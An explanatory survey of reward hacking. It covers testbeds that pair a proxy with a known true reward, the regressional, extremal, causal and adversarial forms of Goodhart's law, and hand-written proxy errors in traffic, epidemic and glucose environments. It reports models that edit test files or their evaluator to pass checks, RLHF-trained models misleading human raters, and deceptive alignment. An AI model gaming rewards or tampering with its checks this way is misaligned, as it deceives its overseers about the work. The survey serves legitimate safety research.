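# Proxy errors in reward-hacking testbeds: what experiments with a known true reward cover and what they miss

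## Proxy rewards, true rewards and experiments that know both

Reward hacking is a failure in which an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what the people who set the score wanted. In most real systems, nobody can measure the damage because nobody can compute the score they really wanted. Some researchers therefore build small experiments with two scores, a flawed one that trains the system and a correct one used only for measurement. What researchers can learn about real training from these experiments depends on the flaws in the training score.

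The systems in these experiments are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and then observes the next state. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, and the designer's wishes affect training only through that reward. For a language model, the prompt is the observation and the text it writes is the action, though researchers often treat a whole response as one action that earns one reward.

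### Two scores

The true reward is the score that measures what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, and it is usually easier to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but optimise click-through rates or watch time because well-being is hard to measure. Reward hacking means increasing the proxy reward in a way that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it.

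The proxy error is the difference between the two scores over all the behaviour the policy could produce. This includes behaviour the policy has not tried yet, where the proxy may match the true reward poorly even if it matches well on everything the policy does at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. The problem arises when optimisation breaks that correlation and the new policy does worse, by the true reward, than the base policy did.

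Almost any proxy can fail like this in principle. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions partly at random), this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a learner can't learn anything from a constant reward. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will perform well, badly or catastrophically. Hackability means only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Experiments are needed to find out whether training moves from the better policy to the worse one, and how much true reward is lost if it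 does.

### Where proxies come from

The simplest proxy is a handwritten formula. Nobody can write one for a helpful answer, so language-model developers learn a score from people instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called raters evaluate a model's outputs. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, and then optimise the policy against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts this method among the important tools for deploying the latest systems.

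Raters usually compare two outputs and pick one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard assumption about these choices, the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives the probability of preferring output a to output b as 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is an underlying score. An output that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being picked. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a raw score of 7 has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point.

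Instead of a trained reward model, developers can also use a judge or a checker. A judge is a language model that they prompt to score outputs, often against a written rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that decides whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria decided in the response's favour. A checker is a program, such as a test suite, that decides whether an output earns reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test file as the checker for arithmetic puzzles and lets the model edit that file, so the model can pass without solving the puzzles.

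### Train on the proxy, score on the true reward

In a known-true-reward testbed, the policy trains on a proxy and the experimenter then scores it on a true reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one of the simplest examples, set on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The proxy gives the agent 50 points for reaching a goal cell and subtracts one point per step. A box stands in the way, and the shorter route pushes it to a spot from which nothing can move it back. The true reward, which the agent never observes, is the proxy score minus 5 points if the box ends up beside a wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner.

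Experimenters can learn little from one trained policy, because a low true reward may simply mean that the policy is bad at everything. They usually train or select a series of policies under rising optimisation pressure, meaning increasingly strong selection for high proxy reward, and plot both proxy and true reward along the series. Pan and colleagues did this in four simulated environments (road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose and an Atari game). They mainly varied network size, but also the number of training steps, the fineness of the actions and the quality of the observations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did the same with language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

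Besides reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, a cruder method that needs no further training of the policy. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization for the proxy.

To say how far either method has moved a policy from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take outputs sampled from the new policy, work out for each one how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the old, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n there is a formula,

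KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 0.64 for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand, and 10 for 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. They also found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they warn against using it to compare one method with another.

The plots often show the true reward rising with the proxy for a while, then falling as the proxy keeps rising. With some of Pan and colleagues' proxies, though, the true reward never fell. The early period in which both rewards improve can also be missing. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The gap between visible and hidden reward widened at every model size. They attribute this to the models being competent enough from the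 outset to lock onto a locally rewarding strategy before they had come across a safer one.

### Why deployments rarely allow it

The protocol requires a true reward that the experimenter can feasibly compute for every policy in the series. A developer who had such a reward would usually train on it instead of a proxy.

Leike and colleagues write that in real applications the true reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. In other cases people can establish the true reward, but not at the scale that training requires. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats the correctness of an answer as something that experts without a time limit can settle, which is impractical for large-scale training. According to Pan and colleagues, the true reward in traffic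 control or epidemic policy may be available only sporadically or not at all. Çağatan and Zhao also note that researchers have mostly discovered recent cases of reward hacking after the fact, in frontier models whose scale, cost and proprietary nature make it impractical to retrain them under controlled conditions.

Khalifa and colleagues set two conditions. The proxy and the true reward must be able to diverge, and the true reward must still be exact and easy to compute. Ordinary mathematics problems fail the first condition because matching the right answer is very nearly the goal. Frontier coding agents fail the second because assessing their work takes laborious judgement and access to private infrastructure. The tasks that meet both conditions are an unusual sample, since success is simple enough to write down and the flaw in the proxy is often put there deliberately. This is reason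 enough to ask what kinds of error the sample contains.

### Four quantities between intention and training

Treating the difference between proxy and true reward as a single gap hides a good deal, because several things can go wrong between what a designer wants and the number that trains the policy. It helps to separate four quantities:

- U, the intended outcome: how good the result really is, by the designer's own lights.
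- H, the rater's judgement: how good the result looks to the person who evaluates it.
- G, the recorded reference score: what goes into the data, and what the experiment treats as the truth.
- P, the trained proxy: the score that the policy trains on.

The closest precedent is Wen and colleagues' distinction between three rewards: an oracle reward (whether the answer is correct), a human reward (whether a person with limited time judges it correct) and a training reward (whether an automatic substitute for that person rates it correct). The extra quantity, G, accounts for differences between a judgement and its record. In their study, participants rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so 75% and 100% confidence were counted identically.

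If all four sit on a common scale, then

U − P = (U − H) + (H − G) + (G − P).

The middle terms cancel, so this holds for any four numbers. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and a policy's average output scores as follows.

| | U | H | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After training | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

After training, the total gap is 4 − 9 = −5. Of this, −2 comes from raters who overrate the output, −1 from the way their judgements enter the record, and −2 from the proxy's failure to match the record. The outcome got worse, but an experimenter who has only G and P would not see this, because the reference score rose from 5 to 7. To them, training would seem to have helped, though by less than the proxy indicated.

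The identity assumes a common scale, which is often a generous assumption. Gao and colleagues were comparing scores of the same kind, all from reward models, but they still had to shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and then rescale them. Comparing minutes of commuting time with a rater's preference requires someone to choose a conversion rate. The averages also depend on the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which writes the gap the other way round, as proxy minus true reward, averages its absolute size over the states and actions that the current policy visits. An error in behaviour that the policy never produces does not affect this average until training leads the policy to that behaviour. Taking absolute sizes also stops errors of opposite sign from cancelling, as they can in the plain sum.

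A reward model that learns from human ratings inherits the raters' weaknesses. If it imitates mistaken raters perfectly, G − P is zero and the entire error is in the raters' judgments, so an experiment that starts from G will not find it.

### A testbed measures only the gaps it contains

A hand-written testbed such as the box-pushing grid has no rater, and the designer's formula serves as both the intention and the recorded score. U equals G by stipulation, so the first two terms add up to zero and only G − P is left to measure.

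The stipulation can fail even in a toy world. Another of the gridworlds tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, and Leike and colleagues concede that their hidden score only approximates that idea. When Çağatan and Zhao ran the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking there, it got about the highest hidden reward available. The transcripts showed that it did so because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked straight onto it. This scored as safe behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model would treat an off-switch it recognised.

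Gold reward models leave out the same two terms for a different reason. A network produces the labels, so the experiment does not cover any difference between labels and human intent. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The remaining term is still worth isolating. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental problem that reward models can be poor proxies even when all their training labels are correct.

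Narrowing one gap does not necessarily narrow the others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge and a strong one, then rescored the outputs with a panel of three frontier models, which they regard as a stronger reference but not as ground truth. With the strong judge, training reward and panel reward stayed close, so G − P was small. But the rubric had left things out, and when strong judges compared the outputs without it, they preferred the model as it was before training. Wen and colleagues, whose design does include U − H, found that training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

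Researchers differ on how realistic they claim their testbeds are. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to its own evaluator to make hacking observable, and says that production systems are not typically set up this way. Khalifa and colleagues use a very similar loophole, but note that others have documented this kind of tampering in production training. Both can be right, because the tampering can occur in production even if models don't typically have this access.

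The size of a gap also doesn't show how it arose. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, covers at least four mechanisms: regressional (selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise), extremal (behaviour moves to where the proxy no longer tracks the goal), causal (acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal) and adversarial (an agent exploits the proxy). Which of these gaps and mechanisms do existing testbeds contain?

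## Four ways a proxy fails when it is optimised

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The four mechanisms come from Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them formulas and subtypes. The paper describes a regulator who cares about a goal, sees only a proxy, and allows only states of the world where the proxy exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold increases optimisation pressure, much as a larger n does in best-of-n sampling.

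Let V be the goal (in a testbed, the true reward), P the proxy, and Z the error, so that P = V + Z.

### Regressional: selecting for noise

In the simplest case, Z is normally distributed noise independent of V. A state with a very high P probably has both a high V and a high Z, so its V will on average be lower than its P. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties is probably worse at it than the best player, who is 6′3″.

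Gao and colleagues give the size of the shortfall. If V and Z are independent and normal,

expected V = mean V + (P − mean V − mean Z) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)).

If V and Z have means of zero and variances of 1 and 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A proxy score of 3 predicts a true score of 2.4, and a proxy score of 6 predicts 4.8. The gap between the proxy score and the predicted true score doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, but the second option is still much better. Because the expected true reward rises linearly with the proxy score, harder selection always increases it. In this case, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy score but not believing the score. A second measure with independent errors will give an estimate of the option's true reward that selection has not inflated.

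This failure is mild enough that one critic denies it is Goodhart's law at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that seven-footers are still better at basketball on average than six-footers, so height is still a good measure at the top of the range. The critic sees only the error that comes with any imperfect correlation, and would reserve the law's name for failures beyond that. The objection seems right for normally distributed noise but is weaker for other distributions.

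### Independent noise with a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal variable that is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being more than 5 above it. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls off as 1/x³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains that when V and Z are normal, a very high P most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high Z. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one enormous component and one ordinary one, and if Z has the heavier tail, the enormous component is nearly always the error.

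*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses several combinations, all with an error independent of the goal.

| Goal V | Error Z | Expected V under harder and harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
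| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than V's | Keeps rising |

The fall in the third row occurs because power-law noise that exceeds a level x overshoots it, on average, by an amount proportional to x. An output with a low V needs more noise to pass the threshold, so the low-V outputs that do pass land further beyond it. With a threshold of 10 and noise whose density falls off as 1/x^3.5, the expected proxy score of a passing output is 16 if its V is 1 and 16.7 if its V is 0. Among the top scorers, higher proxy scores therefore tend to go with lower V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, and that keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

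When the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, selecting by the proxy can lose all the true reward it had gained, but it still never does worse on average than picking at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof of this lower bound as an exercise.

Even when the error has thin tails, expected V can fall temporarily as the proxy score rises. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. V is then almost certainly 4 at a proxy score of 4, −4 at a score of 6, and 4 again at a score of 14. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that expected V eventually grows without limit if the error is independent of V and has a tail thinner than exponential, and V has no upper limit.

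Their main result concerns a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They hope this keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but it may achieve nothing when the error is heavy-tailed. For example, a policy could behave exactly as before except that, one time in a million, it produces an output that scores ten million through error alone. Its average proxy reward would rise by 10. If the original policy produced such outputs with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the KL divergence would be about 0.00003, so the penalty would be negligible, and the true reward would be unchanged.

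Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched for strings that scored unusually high. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for that much divergence. Both models are small by current standards and the search covered almost none of the possible strings, so the results are evidence mainly about these two models.

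If errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward should not keep falling as optimisation continues, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### When the error depends on the outcome

Error that depends on the true value can make a proxy fail under optimisation even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get scores with noise of standard deviation 2, while all others get exact scores. Strong selection then picks mediocre outputs with lucky scores, because mediocre outputs with large errors are far more common than excellent outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker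 tail where the goal is lower. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and sort the outcomes into three forms. In the benign form, the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the outputs with the highest proxy scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the result is benign whatever the correlation between them. But they also construct a case where large errors go with low values of the goal, and there the goal falls to its minimum, faster when the error's tail is thinner. Predicting the outcome therefore requires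 knowing what the outputs with large errors are like, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

### Extremal: leaving familiar ground

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people observe a relation between proxy and goal under ordinary conditions, and selection then moves to conditions where the relation is different. Garrabrant's example uses height as a proxy for basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.

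*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a worked example with three possible responses to a prompt. The proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score.

| Response | Probability at the start | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

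On the starting distribution, this proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability, because C is too rare to affect the figure much. Under best-of-n sampling, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, since the proxy correctly prefers A to B. It falls back to 0.73 with 20 samples and to 0.47 with 100, because by then the samples nearly always include C, which the proxy always scores highest. This happens without any noise or any change to the proxy.

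Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can come about. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough where people fitted it. Someone who fits a straight line to a curve over a short range will not notice the curvature, but selection for extreme values leads to where the curvature matters. In a *change of regime*, the relation was right where people observed it and is really different elsewhere:

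V = P + x if P ≤ a, and V = P + y if P > a.

If a is 10, x is 0 and y is −8, a proxy score of 10 means a true score of 10, and a proxy score of 11 means a true score of 3. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in wind stronger than it can tolerate. More readings in moderate wind would not reveal the problem.

For language models, the unfamiliar ground is text that was scarce in the evaluator's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards such text, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. In the same model, even a crude proxy can improve outcomes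 if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law.

### Causal: acting on the measure

Regressional and extremal failures arise from choosing among available states, while causal failures arise from intervening. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

Manheim and Garrabrant list three places to intervene:

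- **A shared cause.** Two tests both depend on general test-taking skill, so their scores correlate. A teacher who drills that skill raises both, but what then separates one pupil from another is mostly other factors, and each test says less about the other.
- **An intermediary.** The goal affects something that in turn affects the measure. Someone who fixes the intermediate variable cuts the measure off from the goal.
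- **The measure itself.** The teacher changes the recorded marks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

None of this requires a mistaken belief about the initial situation. A developer can have a perfect model of wind speeds and still go wrong by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. If the regulator only selects, without intervening, a wrong causal model makes regressional or extremal error worse but produces no causal failure.

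Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of this mechanism. Researchers have since proposed some. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that a model that learns without accounting for the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. They distinguish the familiar case of a hidden common cause from two other structures, which they call mirror confounding and cascading.

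### Adversarial: someone else's goal

The last mechanism requires a second agent with its own goal, W. In the basketball example, aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The agent may act without any incentive from the regulator, because it knows which proxy the regulator will use. Manheim and Garrabrant name this case after Campbell's law, the principle that using a social indicator to make decisions invites people to corrupt it. In their model, the agent goes first and selects states with a high W × Z, where Z is still the error in the regulator's proxy. If Z averages zero, a high product does not by itself indicate a high W. But the regulator then keeps the states with a high P, most of which have a positive Z, and among those states a high W × Z does indicate a high W.

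Often the regulator does offer an incentive. In the standard story, which may be untrue, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. Formally, the regulator adds the proxy P to the agent's existing goal W, so the agent pursues W + P. In the *normal cobra effect*, the agent changes a cause of P that the regulator overlooked or assumed was fixed. In the *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent only selects more strongly for P, which causes extremal failure or worsens regressional error.

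### Is a trained policy an agent?

Reinforcement learning can fairly be described as a normal cobra effect, with the developer in place of the authorities and the reward in place of the bounty, and under that description reward hacking is adversarial. The policy starts out with some dispositions, training ties them to P, and the policy then finds a cause of P that the developer assumed was fixed, such as a test file the policy can edit.

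The same events can also be described with the developer as the only party. Training is a search the developer runs through possible policies for one that scores high. The search found a policy that edits the test file, and the developer's algorithm kept it. Under this description, the edit is metric manipulation, which is a causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge this ambiguity in a footnote to their example of the teacher who changes marks. They count the change as metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, and as a different case if the teacher is an agent.

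The behaviour is the same under both descriptions, so inspecting the edited file cannot decide between them. It is better to distinguish two senses of "adversarial". In the strict sense, an agent with its own goal exploits the proxy to serve that goal, and showing this requires evidence about what the policy pursues when proxy reward and W diverge. In the broad sense, training finds behaviour that makes the evaluator score wrongly, whatever goal the policy may have. An experimenter can show this with only the output, the score and the true reward. Gao and colleagues define the adversarial form as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, and considered their own models too weak to do so.

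The drawback of the broad sense is that it overlaps with nearly everything else. Response C in the three-response example is an extremal failure, but once training has found it, it is also behaviour that makes the evaluator score wrongly. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raised a similar complaint about the original category, which seemed too broad to be useful. Its definition also refers to agents while the others are statistical, which makes it hard to show that the four are mutually exclusive. The critic later accepted the category but wanted to subdivide it, for instance by separating out agents that corrupt the information reaching the people they work for.

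Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems the best solution. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" then describe how the proxy diverged from the goal, and "adversarial" describes what led it to diverge. Editing a test file, for example, can be both causal and adversarial.

Krakovna and Kumar's 2019 post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* compares what the designer wants with the objective the designer writes down, and then with the objective the agent's behaviour reveals. They call gaps between the wish and the written objective design problems, and class them as regressional or extremal. Some extremal problems come from a change of regime, as when a boat in a racing game circles to hit the same reward blocks instead of following the track. Others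 come from model insufficiency, as when an agent breaks a vase because its reward leaves out vases.

Tampering occurs between the written objective and the code that implements it. The reward depends on the goal but also on something else the agent can change, such as the parameters of the reward function, and the agent raises the reward by changing that. Krakovna and Kumar class this as causal. They could not find a definite place for the adversarial form, because an adversary can exploit any difference between what the designers want and what they implement. They do use the adversarial label, in its strict sense, for deceptive alignment, in which a trained model with its own objective behaves well during training because doing so serves that objective.

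### Telling them apart in an experiment

A testbed lets the experimenter plot the true reward, add labels and change what the policy can reach. The mechanisms predict different results.

| Mechanism | True reward as the proxy rises | More labels | No access to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional (normal noise) | Rises, but more slowly | Narrow the gap | No change |
| Extremal | Rises, then falls, possibly below its starting level | Help if they cover the new behaviour | No change |
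| Causal (metric manipulation) | Need not move | No help | Closes the gap |
| Adversarial (strict) | Any of these | Help until the agent finds another flaw | Stops manipulation only |

The true-reward curve alone rarely shows which type of failure occurred. Heavy-tailed independent noise can also make the true reward rise and then fall, though a fall below the starting level rules it out. Flat curves are ambiguous too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained models for legal reasoning, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while the true reward stayed near zero. Citations and legalese increased, as the proxy was designed to encourage. This looks like a causal failure, in which the policy learned the surface features of good legal reasoning but did not reason better, but a weak Goodhart effect that had already reached its plateau would look much the same.

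The labels that reduce noise differ from those that reduce extremal error. Averaging four independent labels for each output cuts an error variance of 0.25 to 0.0625, and a proxy score of 3 then predicts a true score of 2.8 instead of 2.4. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share. Reducing extremal error requires labels on the kinds of outputs the optimised policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate from their fitted curves that retraining the reward model on new labels in several rounds would recover some of the lost true reward, but not the part lost to regressional error.

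Even when the labels are correct, adding more brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled comparisons between responses from the starting policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41% if K is large enough not to constrain it.

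The most direct test for causal failure is to cut off the policy's access to the measure. Garrabrant notes that causal failure disappears if one only selects worlds where the proxy is already high, instead of acting to raise it. An experiment can do the equivalent by making the test file read-only, or by scoring finished work with a copy of the checker that the policy cannot alter. If the gap between proxy and true reward closes, the policy was manipulating the measure. Garrabrant also suggests keeping the proxy secret from an adversary that is not superintelligent. This works less well against a policy in training, because each reward reveals something about how the measure works.

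None of these tests identifies the strict adversarial form, because an agent with its own goal can use any of the other mechanisms. To identify it, the experimenter has to change the policy's incentives, for example by making the exploit lower proxy reward while still serving the suspected goal, and see whether the policy keeps using it.

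## Reward functions written by hand: wrong weights, wrong measure, too narrow a scope

When an experimenter writes both the true reward and the proxy by hand, the proxy error is the difference between two formulas that anyone can read. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out that designing the gap, instead of discovering it afterwards, also lets the experimenter measure exactly how much a remedy helps. Pan and colleagues wrote nine such proxies, and later researchers have reused several of them.

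### Four environments and nine proxies

In the traffic environment, the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. The cars either merge onto a highway from an on-ramp or pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one. In the epidemic environment, the policy receives daily test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, but not the true number of infections. Each day it tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five stages. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river, using the pixels on the screen as input.

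Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three types, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats this taxonomy. In a misweighting, the proxy has the same terms as the true reward but gives them different relative importance. In an ontological error, the proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept. In a scope error, the proxy measures over too small an area or too short a time.

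| Environment | Proxy | Type | Does true reward fall? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses mean velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
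| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell with five of the nine proxies: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. With four of those five, it fell abruptly once the policy network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

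These counts are weak evidence about which type of error is more dangerous, because there are only a few proxies of each type and the researchers chose them. The results also depend on how the researchers increased optimisation pressure. They mark the Riverraid misweighting as harmless, but when they trained one agent on it for longer, true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Counting that case as harmful would make two of the four misweightings harmful.

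The traffic results raise a similar doubt, because a proxy not marked as harmful seems to have produced some bad policies. The main results list two traffic misweightings and mark only one as harmful. For a separate benchmark on detecting bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies by comparing their true reward with that of others. Seven of the ten policies from a misweighted proxy on the merging road were labelled "problematic", as were nine of the twelve from one on the bottleneck. The paper does not say which of the two listed misweightings applies to which road.

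### Wrong weights

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the true reward for a driving policy is −(commute time in minutes + 0.5 × acceleration score). The proxy reward uses a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

| Policy | Commute | Acceleration score | True cost | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 20 | 4 | 22 | 20.4 |
| Aggressive | 18 | 10 | 23 | 19 |

The smooth policy is better by the true cost and worse by the proxy. The aggressive policy saves two minutes but adds six points of acceleration, so the two policies tie when the weight on acceleration is one third. A proxy weight of 0.4 would still be wrong, but it would rank the policies correctly. A weight of 0.1 would also rank them correctly on a road where aggressive driving saved only half a minute.

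More generally, let the true weight be a and the proxy weight be b, with b smaller than a. If training finds the policy with the lowest proxy cost, then compared with the best policy by the true cost,

loss of true reward ≤ (a − b) × extra acceleration.

The new policy has the lower proxy cost, so its shorter commute at least makes up for the extra acceleration at weight b. The true loss is therefore at most a − b times the extra acceleration. In the example this limit is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and the actual loss is 1. Underweighting a term does harm only where the policy can trade that term for something else, and the amount it can trade limits the harm. This may be why underpenalising lane changes lowered true reward while underpenalising acceleration apparently did not, though Pan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

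An error of this kind is the same every time the same drive is scored, so averaging repeated scores does not reduce it. The error does differ from one policy to another, but if those differences behaved like independent, normally distributed noise, true reward would have kept rising in the longer Riverraid training instead of falling.

Misweighting fits extremal Goodhart better, specifically as model insufficiency. An unskilled policy can improve on every term at once, so improving a proxy with the wrong weights can still improve the true reward. A skilled policy has already made those improvements and can only gain by trading one term for another, and which trades count as gains depends on the weights. The sharp transition with lane changes is not a regime change, because the policy's behaviour changed abruptly but the relation between the proxy and true reward formulas stayed the same.

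### Missing terms

The epidemic proxy that ignores political cost is an odd fit for the ontological type. It leaves political cost out rather than measuring it in another way, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Reclassifying it as a misweighting would change the tally to two of five misweightings and two of three ontological errors.

With this proxy, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. That kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so its policy did well on everything the proxy measured. But it also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues suggest could cause unrest.

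Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse omissions like this in general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some. A system optimises a fixed proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with 1 each of those and 7 each of diversity and well-being (the starting values are invented). Utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still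 go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility has by then fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

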